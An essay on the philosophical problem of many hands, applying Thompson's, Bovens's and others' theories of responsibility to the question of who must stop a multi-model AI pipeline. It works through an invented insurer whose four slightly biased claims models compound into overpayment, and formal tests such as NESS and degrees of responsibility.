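# The problem of many hands and responsibility for stopping multi-model AI systems

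## The problem of many hands and the parts of a multi-model AI system

In ethics and political theory, the problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in a 1980 article on government officials. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, later applied it to large organisations of every kind.

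A multi-model pipeline is an AI system in which several models and software tools pass work to one another to complete one task. Its parts can come from several companies, and several teams can be responsible for them. If the pipeline goes wrong, someone has to stop all of it. The problem of many hands may then return in a narrower form, because many people helped run the system and it is hard to say which of them was responsible for stopping it.

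### From government offices to complex organisations

Thompson (1980) observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that in a modern state "many different officials contribute in many different ways to decisions and policies", which "makes it difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any official". He thought that the two usual replies, placing all responsibility on whoever sits at the top of the hierarchy or spreading it over the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ascribe responsibility to individuals by the ordinary criteria, under which people answer for what they cause unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

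Part of his target was a habit among moral philosophers. They were busy with the question of "dirty hands", whether public life may require an official to do things that would be wrong in private life, and they tended to picture that official alone with the dilemma, gathering the information and carrying out the decision single-handedly. Real government does not work like that. With many officials involved, as Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, put it, it is "difficult even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Read strictly, this means that a perfect record of who did what would not always settle the matter. (Note that the word is "difficult". He did not think it impossible, and spent much of his later work showing how far one can get.)

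The argument does not depend on the people being civil servants. Bovens's 1998 book, *The Quest for Responsibility*, is about complex organisations, and he explained the wider scope in a related essay, *The Corporate Republic*. Many citizens, he wrote, could not care less whether they lose their way in the corridors of a public health service or of a private health insurer. They care that they are one person facing an organisation with lawyers, researchers and an unlimited lifespan. Thompson also extended his own claim to oil spills and bank failures in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, took climate change as their example, where there is no single organisation.

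In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens considers the problem from the position of a court or parliament that wants an explanation and does not know whom to summon. He writes that many people handle a policy, and that new members of a committee conform to its existing rules (or what they think those rules are), add a few of their own, and often leave before anyone applies the new rules or notices that they work badly. He calls the result an interplay between "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He also lists four ways to proceed. The court or parliament can hold responsible the organisation, its head, any of its members, or each individual in proportion to what they did.

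Bovens's outsider mostly has trouble finding out who did what, and better records would help with that. But Thompson's "even in principle" describes a difficulty that could remain however good the records are. An AI pipeline that logs every message between its components may therefore do much to solve the first difficulty without reducing the second.

### Responsibility before and after the event

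As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the question "What is a person responsible for?" can be about fault, as after an accident, or about duties, such as a parent's duty to care for a child or an employee's duty to do a job. Backward-looking responsibility means being blameworthy, accountable or liable for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure that something happens or does not happen.

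Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart draw finer distinctions in a later book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they treat obligation and virtue (a readiness to take on obligations with good judgement) as forward-looking senses of responsibility, and accountability, blameworthiness and liability as backward-looking ones. The last three often apply together, but they need not. An engineer who has to explain why she did not halt a failing system is accountable. If her explanation is good, she is not to blame, though her employer may still be liable for the damage.

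A duty to stop a system is forward-looking. If anyone has it, they have it before anything goes wrong. Blame is backward-looking and depends on that duty. Accusing someone of failing to stop the system is fair if stopping it was their job, but much weaker if they merely happened to be nearby. Thompson's remedy for organisations relies on the same link between duty and blame. He would name particular people to oversee an organisation's structure and correct its defects, which he calls design responsibility, so that everyone knows who should answer for the next failure.

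Accountability needs a tighter definition than its everyday use, which covers almost anything good about an institution. Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor, who is a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or even a journalist. The actor is obliged, formally or informally, to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

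Bovens uses "may" deliberately. In his view, being held to account differs from merely handing over information because consequences are possible, even if none follow in a given case. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The consequences can come from a different body than the one that asked the questions, and they can be as informal as a ruined reputation.

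This definition separates accountability from transparency and control, which people commonly confuse with it. Both distinctions matter for AI systems. A dashboard that shows every action of every model gives a forum information to work with, but if no forum looks at it and nobody has to explain what it shows, no one is accountable. Bovens uses "control" to mean having power over something, including through orders, incentives and rules set in advance. Accountability is only one form of control. An emergency stop button gives an operator control, even if no one ever questions the operator about using it. A manager who has no such button may still have to answer the board's questions.

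Bovens's accountability looks back at what people did, but he adds that it also affects what they do in the first place, because people who expect a hard judgement change their behaviour beforehand. This is a large part of the reason for wanting accountability in multi-model AI systems. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, makes a similar point about incentives. He uses "responsibility" for having contributed to an outcome and "accountability" for having to answer for it, and argues that the means of accountability lose their force when the people who must answer for an outcome are not those who contributed to it.

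Bovens's actor is an individual or an organisation, and a model is neither. A model can cause harm, and is sometimes its most important cause. It can also generate text that reads like an explanation. But it holds no office, a regulator cannot fine it, and it has no career to lose. Models should therefore be counted among the causes of harm, and the people and firms who build, sell and run them among the parties who can answer for it. These causes and parties need not match one to one.

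### What a pipeline contains

A component is any one model, tool or piece of software inside a pipeline. The models take in text, images or figures and return an output. Often they run on the vendor's computers, and the pipeline sends them requests over the internet. A team that uses such a model can stop sending it requests but cannot switch it off. The vendor can cut off one customer or withdraw the model from all of them.

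Tools are ordinary programs that a model's output can trigger, such as one that searches a database, sends an email or transfers money. They allow the output to have effects beyond the text itself. The orchestrator is the software or model that assigns work to the other components and collects their results. In a simple pipeline, it is a fixed script that calls the components in order. In a more elaborate one, it is a model that chooses the next component as it goes and may start extra copies of some components to work in parallel.

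Credentials are less visible. They are the keys and passwords that let a component into other systems, such as the insurer's customer records or bank account. A credential does nothing by itself, but it stays valid until it expires or somebody cancels it, regardless of what happens to the component that was using it.

A multi-model system also involves teams of people, each of which usually sets up its own components, chooses their limits and watches their output. Vendors supply these teams. In AI regulation, a provider develops and supplies a model or system and a deployer uses it, though one company can be both.

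If someone switches off one model in the middle of a pipeline, the rest may well keep running, because engineers design pipelines to survive network failures and vendor outages. The orchestrator retries the request and, if that fails, sends it to a substitute model or skips the step. Unless someone has built in a special signal, the orchestrator handles a deliberate shutdown the same way as a crash, because in both cases it gets no answer.

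If the shutdown holds and no substitute takes over, the components further down the line still have work, because jobs that had already passed the stopped model are waiting in a queue. Copies that the orchestrator has already started can keep running after it is switched off, unless they were designed to stop with it. Cancelling the credentials blocks further access to outside systems but does not reverse requests they have already accepted. A bank that has accepted a payment order, for example, will normally carry it out.

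Stopping the whole system means ending all of this activity, including copies, queued jobs and instructions already sent to other systems. In a pipeline with several owners, this requires separate actions, including some that only a vendor can take, some that only a particular team can take, and some that only a third party such as the bank can take. Stopping the system can therefore depend on many people, just as many people can contribute to the harm.

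### An insurer's claims pipeline

In this invented example, an insurer uses four models in sequence to process household claims. Three vendors supply the models and three teams run them. Each model receives a claim and a payment amount, does its part, and passes on a new amount. An orchestrator moves each claim from one model to the next, and a tool at the end sends the payment order to the bank.

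Every model has a slight upward bias. It passes on a figure 3% higher than a correct model would have passed on from the same input. Each team checks its models against a tolerance of 5%, so every check comes out fine. Here is what happens to a claim that should pay €1,000:

| Model | Its job | Vendor | Team | Sum after this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the documents and totals the loss | A | Intake | €1,030.00 |
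| 2 | Adjusts for local repair prices | B | Assessment | €1,060.90 |
| 3 | Applies the terms of the policy | C | Assessment | €1,092.73 |
| 4 | Sets the final payment | A | Payments | €1,125.51 |

The errors multiply, so four errors of 3% make the insurer pay out 1.03⁴ = 1.126 times the correct amount, or 12.6% too much. Suppose harm begins at 8%, because beyond that point the insurer has to raise premiums for everyone else. The overpayment is well above that threshold, although no model in the pipeline has exceeded its own limit.

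The running total first goes over 8% at model 3 only because that model comes third, which is not a good reason to blame it. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the final total, and if the same four models were put in a different sequence, whichever came third would take the total over 8%.

Correcting any one model would not bring the overpayment under 8%, because the errors in the other three would still compound to 1.03 to the third power, or 1.093, an overpayment of 9.3%. Correcting two would reduce it to 6.1%. The assessment team runs two of the four models, so it could end the harm by itself if it corrected both. So could vendor A. Neither has an obvious reason to, because each sees a 3% error against a 5% limit and neither sees the total. The intake team and the payments team run one model each, so neither could get the overpayment under 8% by itself, however careful it was.

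If all four models used their full 5% limits, the total error would come to 21.6%, and each team would still report no problem. Keeping the total under 8% with four equal errors would take a limit of about 1.9% for each model. The 5% limit may have been sensible for each model alone, but no one set a limit for the four together.

Probably the best objection to calling the example hard is that the payments team could simply stop paying, since the last component in a strict sequence is a choke point. But this would delay payment to every honest claimant because of an error that the team's own checks do not show. If the team switches off only model 4, the orchestrator may use a substitute, or the other three models will keep working and inflated claims will accumulate, to be paid when model 4 comes back. Payment orders already at the bank will go through regardless. The team's control over payments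 also does not by itself give it a duty to halt them, or a forum that will ask why it didn't.

All three teams' models are within tolerance, and so are the vendors' products, but the insurer is overpaying by an eighth. The set-up leaves open who may halt the orchestrator, who may cancel the credentials, who would call the bank, and who in the pipeline must stop the overpayment.

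## Thompson's defence of personal responsibility and the excuses he rejects

Everyone at the insurer has an excuse. The intake team's model was within tolerance, the assessment team did not know about the other teams' errors, and the payments team could not stop paying without hurting honest claimants. Thompson built much of his 1980 article around excuses of this sort. He matched them to the criteria of responsibility and worked out when they remove responsibility and when they only reduce it. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the article, he took the method from J. L. Austin, a philosopher who studied the excuses people really make. (The site's owner does not vouch for the notes, so points that rest on them alone are less certain.)

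### The two criteria

In his 2017 chapter, Thompson calls the two ordinary criteria of responsibility causal and volitional. The causal criterion is that the person's acts or omissions caused the outcome, and the volitional criterion is that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

Anyone who meets both criteria is responsible, and whether someone meets them does not depend on how many other people do. So the number of contributors to an outcome does not by itself excuse any of them. To be excused, a person has to show that they were not a cause, did not know, or could not have acted differently.

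For the causal criterion, Thompson starts from the but-for test, under which someone is a cause of an outcome only if it would not have happened without that person's act or omission. This test sets only a threshold. Degrees of responsibility come from the volitional criterion, because people can be more or less able to do otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually require a control condition and an epistemic condition for praise or blame. These correspond to the two halves of the volitional criterion, compulsion and ignorance.

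Being a cause in this sense does not establish much. Thompson borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between causal factors and causal citations. A causal factor is any one of the many conditions that produced the outcome, while a causal citation is a judgement that picks out one of them as "the cause", or at least as a significant one. Facts alone can show that somebody was a factor, but to cite somebody we usually also need a view of what a person in that position should have done. In Thompson's example, an oil company executive contributed less to a disaster than the rig workers did. If the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty, we may still fairly cite them among the most important causes.

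Of the insurer's three teams, only the assessment team meets the but-for test, because only it could have ended the harm by correcting its own models. That makes it a causal factor, but it isn't a reason to cite the team as the cause, since the team meets the test only because it runs two models and the others run one each. If the insurer moved model 3 to the payments team, the payments team would become the but-for cause without anyone behaving differently.

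Omissions also count. In a note, Thompson lists several ways of causing harm, which he takes from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. One is denying a safeguard against the harm. Whoever set a 5% limit for each model but no limit for the four together may have done this without handling a claim.

### The excuse from alternative cause

Thompson thinks that people use the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" more in offices than in private life because officials are replaceable, so the excuse is more often true of them.

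Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because it defeats itself once everyone may use it. Suppose any of five officials could have signed a harmful order, and one of them did. She argues that a colleague would have signed if she had refused, and so would have been responsible in her place. But that colleague could have said the same of a third official, and so on until the fifth pointed back to her. Each excuse depends on there being someone else who would be responsible, and there is no such person if all the excuses are good.

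One could accept the conclusion that nobody is responsible. Some philosophers think some outcomes are like this, though Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that those who find such shortfalls in individual responsibility do so too quickly. Either way, Thompson needs a causal test that explains why the official who signed was a cause even though the order would have gone out without her.

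Thompson draws on a modified test of causation in Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), which counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Suppose two clerks leak the same secret to the same newspaper on the same day. Neither leak was necessary, because the newspaper had the other one. But each would have been necessary without the other, so both clerks are causes. The official who signed the order is a cause for much the same reason, because if no colleague had been ready to step in, the order would not have gone out without her.

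The intake and payments teams can each point out that the harm would have occurred even if their own model had been perfect. The assessment team can't say this as a team, but if a different engineer looks after each of its two models, each engineer can. All four people who run a model can then truthfully give the same excuse.

The modified test needs a little stretching to fit this case, since the other errors are enough to cause the harm only when all three occur. If one of those three had not occurred, the intake model's error would make the difference between a harmless overpayment of 6.1% and a harmful one of 9.3%. The same is true of every other model. All three teams are therefore causal factors, whether we count teams or engineers, and the excuse fails for all of them.

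The same excuse can be made for failing to stop a system. The payments team could argue that switching off model 4 was pointless because the orchestrator would have sent the claims to a substitute. In an office, the replacement would be a person we could blame, but we can't blame a substitute model. Accepting the excuse once would therefore leave nobody responsible, whereas in the office all five officials would have to be excused first. The excuse fails under the modified test anyway, because without a substitute, leaving model 4 on would have been necessary for the payments to continue. But the team may be right that a different omission mattered more, such as not asking whoever controls the orchestrator to disable the substitute.

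According to Wikisum, Thompson thought the excuse may work where the fault or its consequences are fairly harmless, or where the official can add that someone else would have done worse. The example is Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep a worse man out of it. A payments team that kept model 4 running because it knew the substitute overpaid by even more could offer this defence, but it could hardly plead ignorance as well.

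The same notes list a related excuse, "It's not my job". An official may use it if their office really is remote from the chain of events. Advisers can sometimes use it too, because somebody else took the final decision, but this depends on how much influence they had.

None of the three teams is remote, because every claim passes through all of their models. A minister can consider an adviser's figure and reject it, but model 2 automatically starts from the intake figure, and in the pipeline as described no person reviews that figure before the payment order reaches the bank. The intake team therefore has a weak case for calling itself a mere adviser. The vendors have a better case, since people at the insurer chose to buy their models, but how much better depends on what the vendors told them about the bias.

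"It's not my job" is a much better excuse when the charge is failing to stop the pipeline. The excuse is sound if nobody assigned the intake team to halt payments and nothing else about its position gave it that duty. The team is still a cause of the overpayment, but causing it is a different charge from failing to stop the pipeline.

### Ignorance and compulsion

Thompson thinks ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Ignorance is deliberate when, for example, officials arrange not to know something so that they can deny knowledge of it later. It is negligent when people fail to find out what they should have, and he thinks the standard for this should depend partly on how much is at stake for society and how well blame would deter others.

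An executive can be responsible for a drilling team's skipped procedure without having foreseen that specific lapse, if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. They are probable when a company gives its crews strong incentives to finish fast. A good reason for this rule is that precautions work against kinds of mistake. An inspection can catch skipped steps whichever crew skips them, so an executive can order inspections without knowing which crew will make the mistake. Ignorance should excuse people only if they lacked the knowledge they needed to act better.

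The mistake at the insurer was a familiar one, in which small errors each pass their own check but accumulate. Engineers who make physical parts work out how tolerances add up before they assemble them. Without seeing anyone else's figures, a team that knew there were four models, each with a 5% limit, could have worked out that the total error might reach 21.6%. The risk of errors accumulating would not be remote even if, as the team might reasonably reply, errors usually fall on both sides and cancel out. If each of four 3% errors was equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the chance that all four were too high would be one in sixteen.

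The excuse is weaker for some teams than for others. The assessment team has the weakest case because it sees the errors of both model 2 and model 3, which together come to 6.1%, more than the 5% it allows for either. The payments team sees only the error of model 4, but it sends out the final sum and could have compared a few finished payments with the original documents. The intake team sees nothing that happens after its own step and may not know how many models follow. If nobody told it and it had no reasonable way to find out, its ignorance excuses it for the total until someone shows it the total.

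Officials who plead compulsion rarely mean that anyone physically forced them. They usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain still chooses what to do, even though he did not choose to be in that position. Having few options therefore does not remove responsibility, but it does change what we can blame someone for, because we have to compare what they did with what they realistically could have done. Thompson writes that US regulators perhaps had to let the oil companies take the greater risks of drilling in deep water, but that they had the authority to insist on a matching investment in safety.

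Emanuela Ceva and a co-author are stricter still. Writing about corruption in public institutions, they argue that officeholders who give in to a threat are individually blameworthy for what they then do in office, even if they had good personal reasons to give in.

The payments team resembles the captain most, because it seemed to face a choice between holding up every honest claim and paying every inflated one. But once it suspected a problem, it could have paid most of each claim and held back the rest, asked the other teams for their error figures, or gone to a manager with authority over all three. So compulsion may excuse the team for not halting all payments, but not for doing nothing. The assessment team faced no such dilemma, since it could have corrected both of its models without delaying anyone's claim.

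### Describing the outcome more exactly

Thompson also advises being as precise about the outcome as about the people held responsible for it. On a strict causal test, perhaps no individual caused the environmental harm from an oil spill. But if we describe the outcome as a failure to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well, we are more likely to find the individuals responsible.

In a pipeline, the charge "caused the loss" might be replaced with "failed to check the alarm settings". Suppose the insurer's monitoring software raises an alarm when a model's error passes 5%, and a supervisor must review this setting whenever the insurer adds a model. She skipped the review when the insurer added model 4. It would be hard to show that she caused the loss, because we would have to know what she would have found and what the teams would have done about it. But she clearly failed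 to check the settings. The review was her job, she knew about it, nothing prevented her from doing it, and nobody else was going to do it.

The outcomes can also be continuing practices. If the insurer tests models one at a time, year after year, the managers who keep this up can be responsible for the practice itself.

One drawback of this advice is that the supervisor answers only for a skipped review, a much smaller matter than overpaying every claim by an eighth. Thompson accepts this, writing in 2014 that we can hold people responsible for specific and substantial mistakes without holding them responsible for the whole disaster. Another is that saying someone "failed to" do something assumes they should have done it. The oil industry has usual precautions to judge this by, but if the insurer had never asked anyone to review the alarm settings, "did not check them" would describe every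 employee, and the more exact description would not help us find who was responsible. The advice works best in organisations that have already divided up their tasks clearly.

### Harm beyond the sum of the faults

Thompson concedes that even the most careful search for responsible individuals runs into a limit. The people whose mistakes directly caused a disaster may be no more culpable than those above them, and the errors of those above them, taken one at a time, are still tiny next to the damage. Once we have blamed everyone as far as we fairly can, he thinks, the harm still exceeds the sum of what the individuals did. (This is why he goes on to propose design responsibility.)

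The gap he has in mind is between harm and fault. It is not really arithmetical, since four errors of €30 on a €1,000 claim add up to €120 and the insurer overpays by €125.51, so compounding adds only €5.51. If we judge each team only by its own limit, none is at fault, yet policyholders still pay higher premiums.

Miller (2021), in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, argues that in most cases of this kind specific members are responsible, and no responsibility is left over. People who act in a group can do more harm and therefore owe others more care. Someone who buys one spare part for a car can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously, but a manufacturer that buys a million of them can't, since at least one will probably fail. Groups also make mistakes more likely, because each member sees only part of what the group does. Members should therefore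 investigate more and ask more questions than if they were acting alone.

Miller's main example is an ignition switch. One of a car company's three engineers thinks the switch is unsafe, another has doubts, and the senior engineer insists that it is safe. By company policy they vote and issue a single report, which the senior engineer writes. The board defers to the design executive, as policy also requires, and approves the switch by nine votes to one. It later triples production, and six drivers die. At each step someone can plead that they followed the rules or saw only part of the evidence. Miller still blames the senior engineer for not reconsidering despite his colleagues' doubts, and the other engineers for not raising theirs outside the formal channels. She also blames whoever designed a safety process with only three reviewers and no room for dissent. People with enough knowledge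 and authority to shape a group's rules have what she calls caretaker obligations towards it. In a variation on the case, she clears an engineer who protested repeatedly and lost her position for it.

If Miller is right, Thompson's sum is too low, because skipping a check looks trivial beside a disaster only by the standards of private life. A team that accepts a 3% error on one €1,000 claim gives away €30, but on 10,000 such claims it gives away €300,000, and a team with that much money passing through its model should look harder at what happens to its figures afterwards. Her standard also weakens the intake team's plea of ignorance, the only excuse about the total that was not rejected above. She would excuse an employee who knew nothing of a decision or had no influence on it. The intake team influences every payment, so perhaps it should have asked how many models came after its own.

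This is an improvement, since Thompson thinks the standard of negligence should rise with the stakes, but I don't think it removes the limit.

 

Her claim covers most cases but not all. In another of her examples, a dozen pilots destroy a town because a typing error on an order tripled their bomb load, fog hid the damage, and the enemy jammed their radios. She allows that the pilots may be blameless. If the people who drew up the orders had also taken all the care anyone could ask of them, on her account no one would be to blame. András Szigeti accepts this result in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* He argues that harm comes either from culpable individuals, who must answer for it, or without culpable wrongdoing by anyone, in which case the victims may still deserve redress but nobody is responsible. His position is consistent, but Thompson's practical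 worry remains, because if no one is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about the cause.

Higher standards for everyone can also make organisations work less well. Their members get things done by relying on one another's work, and three teams that each recheck the whole pipeline would lose much of that benefit. If each team instead assumes that another is checking the total, nobody checks it. Caretaker obligations avoid this by falling on fewer people. At the insurer, they would fall on whoever approved the limits and connected the models. Miller extends similar duties to the producers of artificially intelligent agents, who must design and restrain them much as the owner of a dangerous dog must confine it.

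But when a pipeline spans several companies, there may be nobody with authority over all of it. Miller thinks people can have duties even in a group with no central structure. For example, sunbathers who could save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain should at least try to organise one. By the same reasoning, the insurer's teams and vendors should at least try to compare their error figures. However, this duty doesn't give any of them the power to halt the others' models.

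## When a group causes harm and no member is responsible: definitions and formal tests

Szigeti accepts that harm can occur without anyone being responsible for it, while Miller thinks this is rare. Deciding whether a particular harm is such a case requires an exact definition, and the main authors don't share one. They differ most on whether the group itself has to be responsible when its members are not.

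### Whether the group must be responsible

Thompson and Bovens both describe a difficulty in identifying responsible individuals, and neither includes the group's own responsibility in the problem. Bovens does list holding the whole organisation responsible, but as one of four ways to proceed once the problem has arisen. Van de Poel and Zwart define the problem even more loosely, as one of "attributing or allocating individual responsibility in collective settings" (quoted in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*). This includes looking for the culprit after a failure and for somebody to take on a task that needs collective action. Under this definition, a company that can't settle who should be able to halt its pipeline has the problem before any harm occurs.

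Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart use a stricter definition in their 2015 book. For them, the problem of many hands occurs only if it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome and unreasonable to hold any of the individuals responsible for it. An avalanche doesn't qualify because no collective is responsible for it, and a fraud with a known ringleader doesn't qualify because the ringleader can reasonably be held responsible.

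The insurer might well qualify, since one company bought the models, connected them and paid the claims. The case is less clear when several firms run a pipeline between them. The book allows for "occasional collections", people without a common aim whom we can still reasonably expect to organise themselves to prevent a harm. Vendors who have never met might form an occasional collection if we can expect them to compare error figures. If we can't, this definition doesn't apply, even though policyholders lose just as much money.

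The group's responsibility also doesn't determine what each member must do. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) say it seems obvious that we are collectively responsible for climate change, but they call it eccentric to hold each person responsible for all of it. They still think individuals have smaller duties, such as making sure people reach collective agreements to limit climate change.

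The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group really can be responsible when its members are not. In *Responsibility Incorporated*, he says that businesses, universities and churches routinely meet the conditions for being fit to be held responsible: they face significant choices, can recognise the relative value of the options, and can choose accordingly. Their members may have excuses that the organisation lacks. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987 with the loss of almost 200 lives. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, yet the law held no individual responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm. (One doubt about this view is that outsiders often design how an organisation makes its decisions, and it can't always change that, so the organisation may have excuses too.)

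Pettit's more abstract example is a committee that votes on several questions and derives its decision from the answers. Suppose the insurer lets its pipeline run only if three things are true, and three engineers vote on each of them:

| | Records complete? | Errors within limits? | Vendor assurances valid? | So keep it running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
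| Engineer 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three engineers want to stop the pipeline, but under the committee's rule it keeps running. Pettit concludes that none of them is responsible, because they all opposed running it.

The case is less clear in Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation*, which defines a responsibility void as a situation in which different people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. The definition doesn't require the group to be responsible, and Braham and van Hees deliberately leave groups out of their analysis. They point out that each engineer could have voted tactically, answering "no" to all three questions to get the pipeline stopped. If tactical voting is a reasonable option, the engineers had a way to avoid contributing to the outcome, and there is no void. A void exists here only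 if a moral rule forbids voting that way, so they call it "normative".

They may be right about committees in general, but tactical voting is a poor option in a safety review because it would put two false findings on the record. It would be better to let the engineers vote on the conclusion as well. Whoever chose the voting rule could have allowed this, and is an obvious person to question about the result.

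### Voids, fragmentation and dictators

For Braham and van Hees, a person is responsible for a feature of an outcome if she meets three conditions. She must be capable of acting intentionally and telling right from wrong, her conduct must have been a cause, and she must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make her a cause. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking her life does not meet the third condition.

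The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") is a way to decide whether an act caused an outcome. The act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that act.

A responsibility void can arise without any committee. In one of their examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether they will meet at Grand Central Station or Café Central, and they guess differently. Neither had an option with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the failure to meet. The same can happen to people trying to stop a system. Suppose stopping the insurer's pipeline takes two actions, halting the orchestrator and cancelling the credentials, and two engineers who can't reach each other each have time for one. Both halt the orchestrator, and copies already running use the credentials to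 send more payments. Neither engineer could have improved the odds. A written instruction saying who does what would have prevented this void.

They also describe epistemic voids, in which everyone has a false but justified belief that rules out what then happens. In earlier work they argued that voids were unlikely in committees, but they don't find those arguments very convincing in other settings.

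Responsibility is fragmented when at least some of the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. In one example, a hiring committee can choose Ben or Alice, who both work on social choice theory, or Charlie, who is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because she helped to produce the tie and could have voted for Charlie. She is not responsible for the hiring of a man, because voting for the only woman was the best she could do to prevent it. Conversely, the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both features.

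Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure with at least three possible outcomes can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, meaning one person who can force any outcome whatever the others do. They reject dictators as undesirable and usually impossible. They also reject voids, which would let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. The remaining option is fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Someone then has to weigh those features to say who is more to blame, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can dispute the weights.

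The theorem guarantees a void or fragmentation only for some combination of choices, which may be an unlikely one, and it assumes that almost any feature of an outcome could matter. It is still possible to rule out a void for one particular feature. Suppose an engineer has a stop button that reliably halts the whole pipeline, and she knows when to press it. If the pipeline keeps running when it shouldn't, she meets all three conditions. She is not a dictator, because she can force a stop but not a correct payment, and responsibility for the size of the payments can still be fragmented among the teams.

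### The lake and the insurer

A case from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson shows why the choice of causal test matters. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it, so the lake would have been poisoned even if one of them had poured nothing. By the but-for test, none of the three is a cause.

Van de Poel and Sand use the lake to argue against John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of control, which roughly requires that the outcome would have been different if the person had acted differently and everyone else had done the same. None of the three polluters had that kind of control. Van de Poel and Sand think this must be wrong and that all three are equally responsible. They suggest requiring only that the person's act make a difference in at least one scenario. If A and B had poured their doses and C had not,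 A's dose and B's dose would each have been decisive, and the same holds for the other pairs.

They admit that this condition may be too weak. Suppose a fourth person rinses a cup in the lake and adds a hundredth of a dose. That amount would be decisive if the others had poured 1.99 doses between them, so this person meets the condition. The NESS test avoids this because it considers only what actually happened. Two full doses are enough without the rinsed cup, and one full dose is not enough with it, so the test counts the three polluters as causes but not the person with the cup.

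The insurer's pipeline is equivalent to a case with four polluters in which three doses are enough for harm, because any three of the four models' errors are enough and no two are. An engineer who corrected one model at a time and reran the claims would find a harmful overpayment every time, and might conclude that none of the models was causing it. By the but-for test, she would be right about each model, even though there would be no overpayment if none of them had erred. She would have to correct two models at once to find the fault. By the NESS test, all four errors are causes.

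### Degrees of responsibility

Both tests give a yes or a no. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted a number, because a voter seems less responsible for an election won 11–0 than for one won 6–5. They define the degree of responsibility as

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the contributor decisive. Something that is not a cause gets 0. In the 6–5 election each vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, which makes the degree 1/6. At 1001–0 it is 1/501.

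In the insurance example, correcting one other model makes any given model decisive, so k is 1 and each model's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The degrees add up to 2 because they are not shares of a total and can add up to more than 1. This result assumes that a model is either correct or 3% too high. If a model could also be 5% too low, changing one model in that way would end the harm by itself, and each model's degree would be 1.

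The scores also depend on what counts as a contributor. If the three teams are the contributors, the assessment team gets 1, because it could have ended the harm by itself. The intake and payments teams still get 1/2 each.

Engineers can use the same number to measure fault tolerance. A part with degree 1 is a single point of failure. If three interchangeable parts each have degree 1/3, the system survives the loss of any two. Redundancy therefore makes a system more reliable but lowers each part's degree of responsibility.

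### When nobody raises the alarm

The formula also works for a failure to stop. Suppose n components can each raise an alarm, and the orchestrator halts everything if at least q of them do. Something goes wrong and no alarm is raised. For one silent component to be decisive, q − 1 of the others would have had to raise theirs. So k = q − 1, and the degree is

1/(1 + q − 1) = 1/q.

When no component raises an alarm, each one's degree of responsibility is 1/q, which does not depend on the number of components, n. The 11–0 election is an example with q = 6, because it would have taken six votes to stop the winner. If some components raise an alarm, but their number, a, is less than q, each silent component's degree rises to 1/(q − a), and the components that raised an alarm have a degree of 0.

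The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result in game theory, gives a different answer. It is a contributor's marginal contribution, averaged over every order in which the contributors could be added. If all n components start out sounding the alarm and go silent one at a time in a random order, the system fails to stop once the number of alarms falls from q to q − 1. The component that goes silent in position n − q + 1 causes that drop, so it gets all the responsibility for that order. Every component is equally likely to be in that position, so each gets 1/n, whatever q is.

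With five components, the degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/5 as q, the number of alarms needed, rises from one to five. The Shapley value is 1/5 for every q, so it can't help anyone choose q. It could be useful for splitting a bill for damages, because it divides a fixed total.

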